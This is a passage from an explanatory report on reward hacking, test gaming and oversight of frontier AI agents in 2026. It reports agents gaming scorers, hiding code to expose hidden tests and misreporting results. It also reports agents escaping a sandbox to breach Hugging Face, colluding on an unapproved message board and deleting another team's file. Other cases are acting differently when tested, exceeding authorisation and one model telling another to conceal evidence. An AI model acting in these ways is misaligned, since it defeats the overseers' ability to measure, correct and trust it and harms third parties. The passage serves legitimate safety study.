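The researchers also asked 28 people with AI safety experience to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while the human proposals averaged 20 per cent, but the best automated method beat the best human proposal by only 20 per cent. The people also couldn't see a score and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores makes the agents look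 better than they are.

Some agents tried to exploit that noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One such attempt ranked in the top three for the failure it was meant to repair. The researchers excluded all 39, but such cases are a reason to test a repair on fresh runs before relying on it.

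In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for ways to improve an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. The audit covered only those failures, so the similar results don't mean the two models were almost equally safe in general.

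Nobody tested whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the most important limit for gaming. A model repaired in half an hour might relearn its exploits when training resumes in environments that still reward them. The method also needs a benchmark for each failure, so it can't repair one that nobody has identified. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that much of alignment research is harder to check than these repairs. Automated research could then look convincing while containing serious errors, even if no agent intended to mislead anyone.

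### What correction costs at the frontier

Correction in these experiments was cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus roughly 75 GPU hours to train 150 candidates. Suppose instead that one training run of a large production model occupies all of a company's suitable chips for 60 days. Training ten copies of each of two versions, as the earlier example required, would take 1,200 days. A frontier developer can easily go back to a checkpoint, but will rarely be able to do enough reruns to be sure what caused a problem.

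Repairing environments also takes people's time. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them, or filter out and fix their reward hacks and configuration errors. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and readmitted them only after someone had fixed them. The company later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

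During the later pause in its higher-risk environments, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, and adapted it so that training would not reward models for evading it. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. Institutions also stop processes to inspect them, and this pause took weeks or months, as one in a hospital might. Anthropic has since said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

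Even a quick repair may fix only the exploit that somebody noticed. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit, another soon replaced it, and many of the patches in SocioHack left the mechanism behind a trick available. A developer who fixes one exploit, retrains and no longer sees it has learned little about the others.

Further training of a frontier model can also fail to fix all of a problem. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had sometimes exceeded its authorisation and had not always disclosed its actions accurately. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. Nearly two months later the company released GPT-6.2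 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the previous release, on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. These results don't compare GPT-6.2 Astra with the cancelled version, so they can't show how much of the original fault the extra work removed.

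## What do tests and incidents show about frontier models?

Developers can detect and correct a good deal of gaming, at least in small models and when they already know the exploit. It is harder to tell how well they do this in their strongest models, because they keep their training logs private and outsiders can usually test only the finished product. In independent tests in late 2026, some leading models hardly ever cheated, while others cheated in more than half of their runs.

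### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model attempts each scenario five times, with scenarios spanning 11 environments. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. This definition is broader than reward hacking in the strict sense, since crossing a boundary need not raise any score. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB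 file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
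| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With 125 runs per model, 0.8 per cent is about one run and 4.1 per cent is about five. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If runs were independent, a model that cheats in 3 per cent of runs would have an 11 per cent chance of cheating in at most one of 125. The test therefore can't reliably rank the best few models, though the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be explained by luck.

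### Does developers' effort explain the spread?

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training such models, but their rates of gaming vary widely, so it does not always produce about the same amount. Rates also differ within companies. Anthropic's fell from 14.1 per cent with Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent with Opus 5.5, and Google's range from 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. The amount of gaming therefore depends on developers' choices. Anthropic's repairs to its training environments are one plausible cause of its improvement, but nobody outside the company can tell which change was responsible.

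A more capable model may also cheat less because it can do the task honestly. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploits took hold on hard problems but not on easy ones. Comparing models only on tasks that all of them can solve would help separate ability from honesty. Ability alone doesn't guarantee a low rate of cheating, however. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the strongest models available in June 2026, and it cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up.

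Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 did best, with a cheating rate of 11 per cent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 39 per cent, while Gemini and Grok had rates of 75 and 78 per cent. Gemini and Grok also did worst in Gray Swan's results. But because Muse Spark came second on CheatBench, any OpenAI models it included must have cheated at least 39 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 came out later, so either OpenAI's models improved very quickly or the two tests measure rather different things.

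Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 per cent of the time on a third benchmark, an unfinished one from Goodhart Labs. Its cheating rate was therefore 4, 11 or about 30 per cent, depending on who wrote the tasks.

Small changes within one test can also affect how often a model takes a harmful shortcut. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes tests in which the safe approach kept failing but a harmful tool worked. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, used the harmful tool 2.2 per cent of the time without pressure and 10.5 per cent under the greatest pressure. When the researchers also gave the tool a harmless-sounding name, the rate rose to 40.3 per cent.

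Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, since it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The spread is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not produce a fixed rate of gaming, but weaker evidence about how hard each developer has tried to prevent it.

### A model too dishonest to measure

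METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test suite. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

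METR (2026) normally counts such runs as failures. With this model, the estimate depended almost entirely on that choice.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

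Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. Neither figure is right, because the model might have solved the task in some of those four runs if it had not cheated. Discarding the cheating runs gives 50 per cent, but from only six runs. For several of METR's longest tasks, discarding the cheating runs left no data.

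METR concluded that none of the three estimates was robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR's score was corrupted in the way Campbell described, although it had no influence on how OpenAI had trained the model. The model apparently already tended to cheat before METR tested it, though METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat.

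METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, monitored its use inside the company and told METR about incidents, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says that it didn't change any conclusions after OpenAI's review, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

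### The attack on Hugging Face

A much more serious case followed within weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with reduced safeguards. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

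About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, according to Faisal. One agent's progress could help the rest, so no single agent had to discover the whole attack.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the benchmark, and that OpenAI saw no malicious intent. But in August METR found that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than at stealing answer keys.

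A developer can stop agents from stealing answers by keeping the answers somewhere they can't reach, but this would not be enough for agents that study the scorer, because they could look for any flaw in it. According to METR, the agents resembled the reward-seeking o3 checkpoint and Anthropic's Hacker-Opus, which attacked outside systems in simulations after training on hackable tasks.

Neither account of the motive is certain. Anthropic had to withdraw its own early explanation of similar incidents after testing what its models had written about them. METR's conclusion also covers only the events of 7 to 13 July, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only those, according to Fortune (2026).

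OpenAI's technical report dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May, when they used an internal software store to send one another messages. In early July, agents compromised the store and caused an outage. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw in the store to get out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

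OpenAI was therefore slow to correct the problem in this case, even though it had early evidence. It traced the attack back to May only after its agents had breached another company's systems.

### Low rates and severe cases

In a cheating rate, a harmless shortcut counts as much as an attack on another company. Suppose one model cheats in 5 per cent of tasks, and each case takes an hour to put right. A second model cheats in 0.5 per cent of tasks, but one in 100 of those cases is a break-in that takes 10,000 hours to repair, and the rest take an hour each. Over 1,000 tasks, the first model causes 50 hours of repair work. The second, which cheats a tenth as often, causes about 505 hours on average.

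The second model breaks in once in 20,000 tasks, so a short test of 125 runs would miss this behaviour more than 99 per cent of the time. Real cases may be rarer still. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found four serious incidents.

Public reports give a rough idea of how the severity of misbehaviour varies. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted by type and severity. The model rated 40.7 per cent as negligible, 38.1 per cent as minor and 3.4 per cent, or 121 reports, as severe. Only 217 of the reports concern reward hacking specifically. These figures don't show how likely a severe failure is, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a skipped test, and nobody knows how many tasks went well.

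Gray Swan's results and the Hugging Face attack are therefore compatible. OpenAI may have greatly reduced everyday cheating between June and November, but the chance of a rare, severe case remains unknown. Greater capability can also make each case worse, because a weaker model with the same tendency to cheat could not have escaped the test environment.

### What public tests miss

A fixed set of test scenarios covers only the exploits its writers thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company often writes such tests after identifying a failure. The tests can show whether a known problem has come back, but the flaw that let agents reach Hugging Face was unknown until the agents used it. OpenAI therefore also monitors models in training and in use, and has AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour.

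Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

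This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 had seemed almost unbelievably honest on the Goodhart Labs benchmark, with an average cheating rate of about 10 per cent. When the graders flagged runs as cheating, peralice at first thought the flags were mistakes because the model's explanations looked sound, but the model had misreported the numbers used in its code. It also exploited a flawed task from an ordinary benchmark that wasn't designed to elicit cheating.

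Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests helped rank the models even where the measured rates were wrong.

Test scores are also hard to interpret when developers don't disclose their training data. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but a developer can still train on tasks that resemble them. If the model learns only how to behave in that kind of scenario, its low score overstates how well it respects boundaries elsewhere. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

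In June, METR had warned that it might become *more* concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. One of the incidents OpenAI had reported involved a model telling another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1 per cent five months later is the kind of result METR described, although Gray Swan used different tasks and its figures contain no evidence of evasion.

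METR also wrote that an outside evaluator can't settle the matter by testing a model before release, and needs deep access to the developer's internal systems. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access, similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic says some of the underlying evidence, including information about training, can't be made public.
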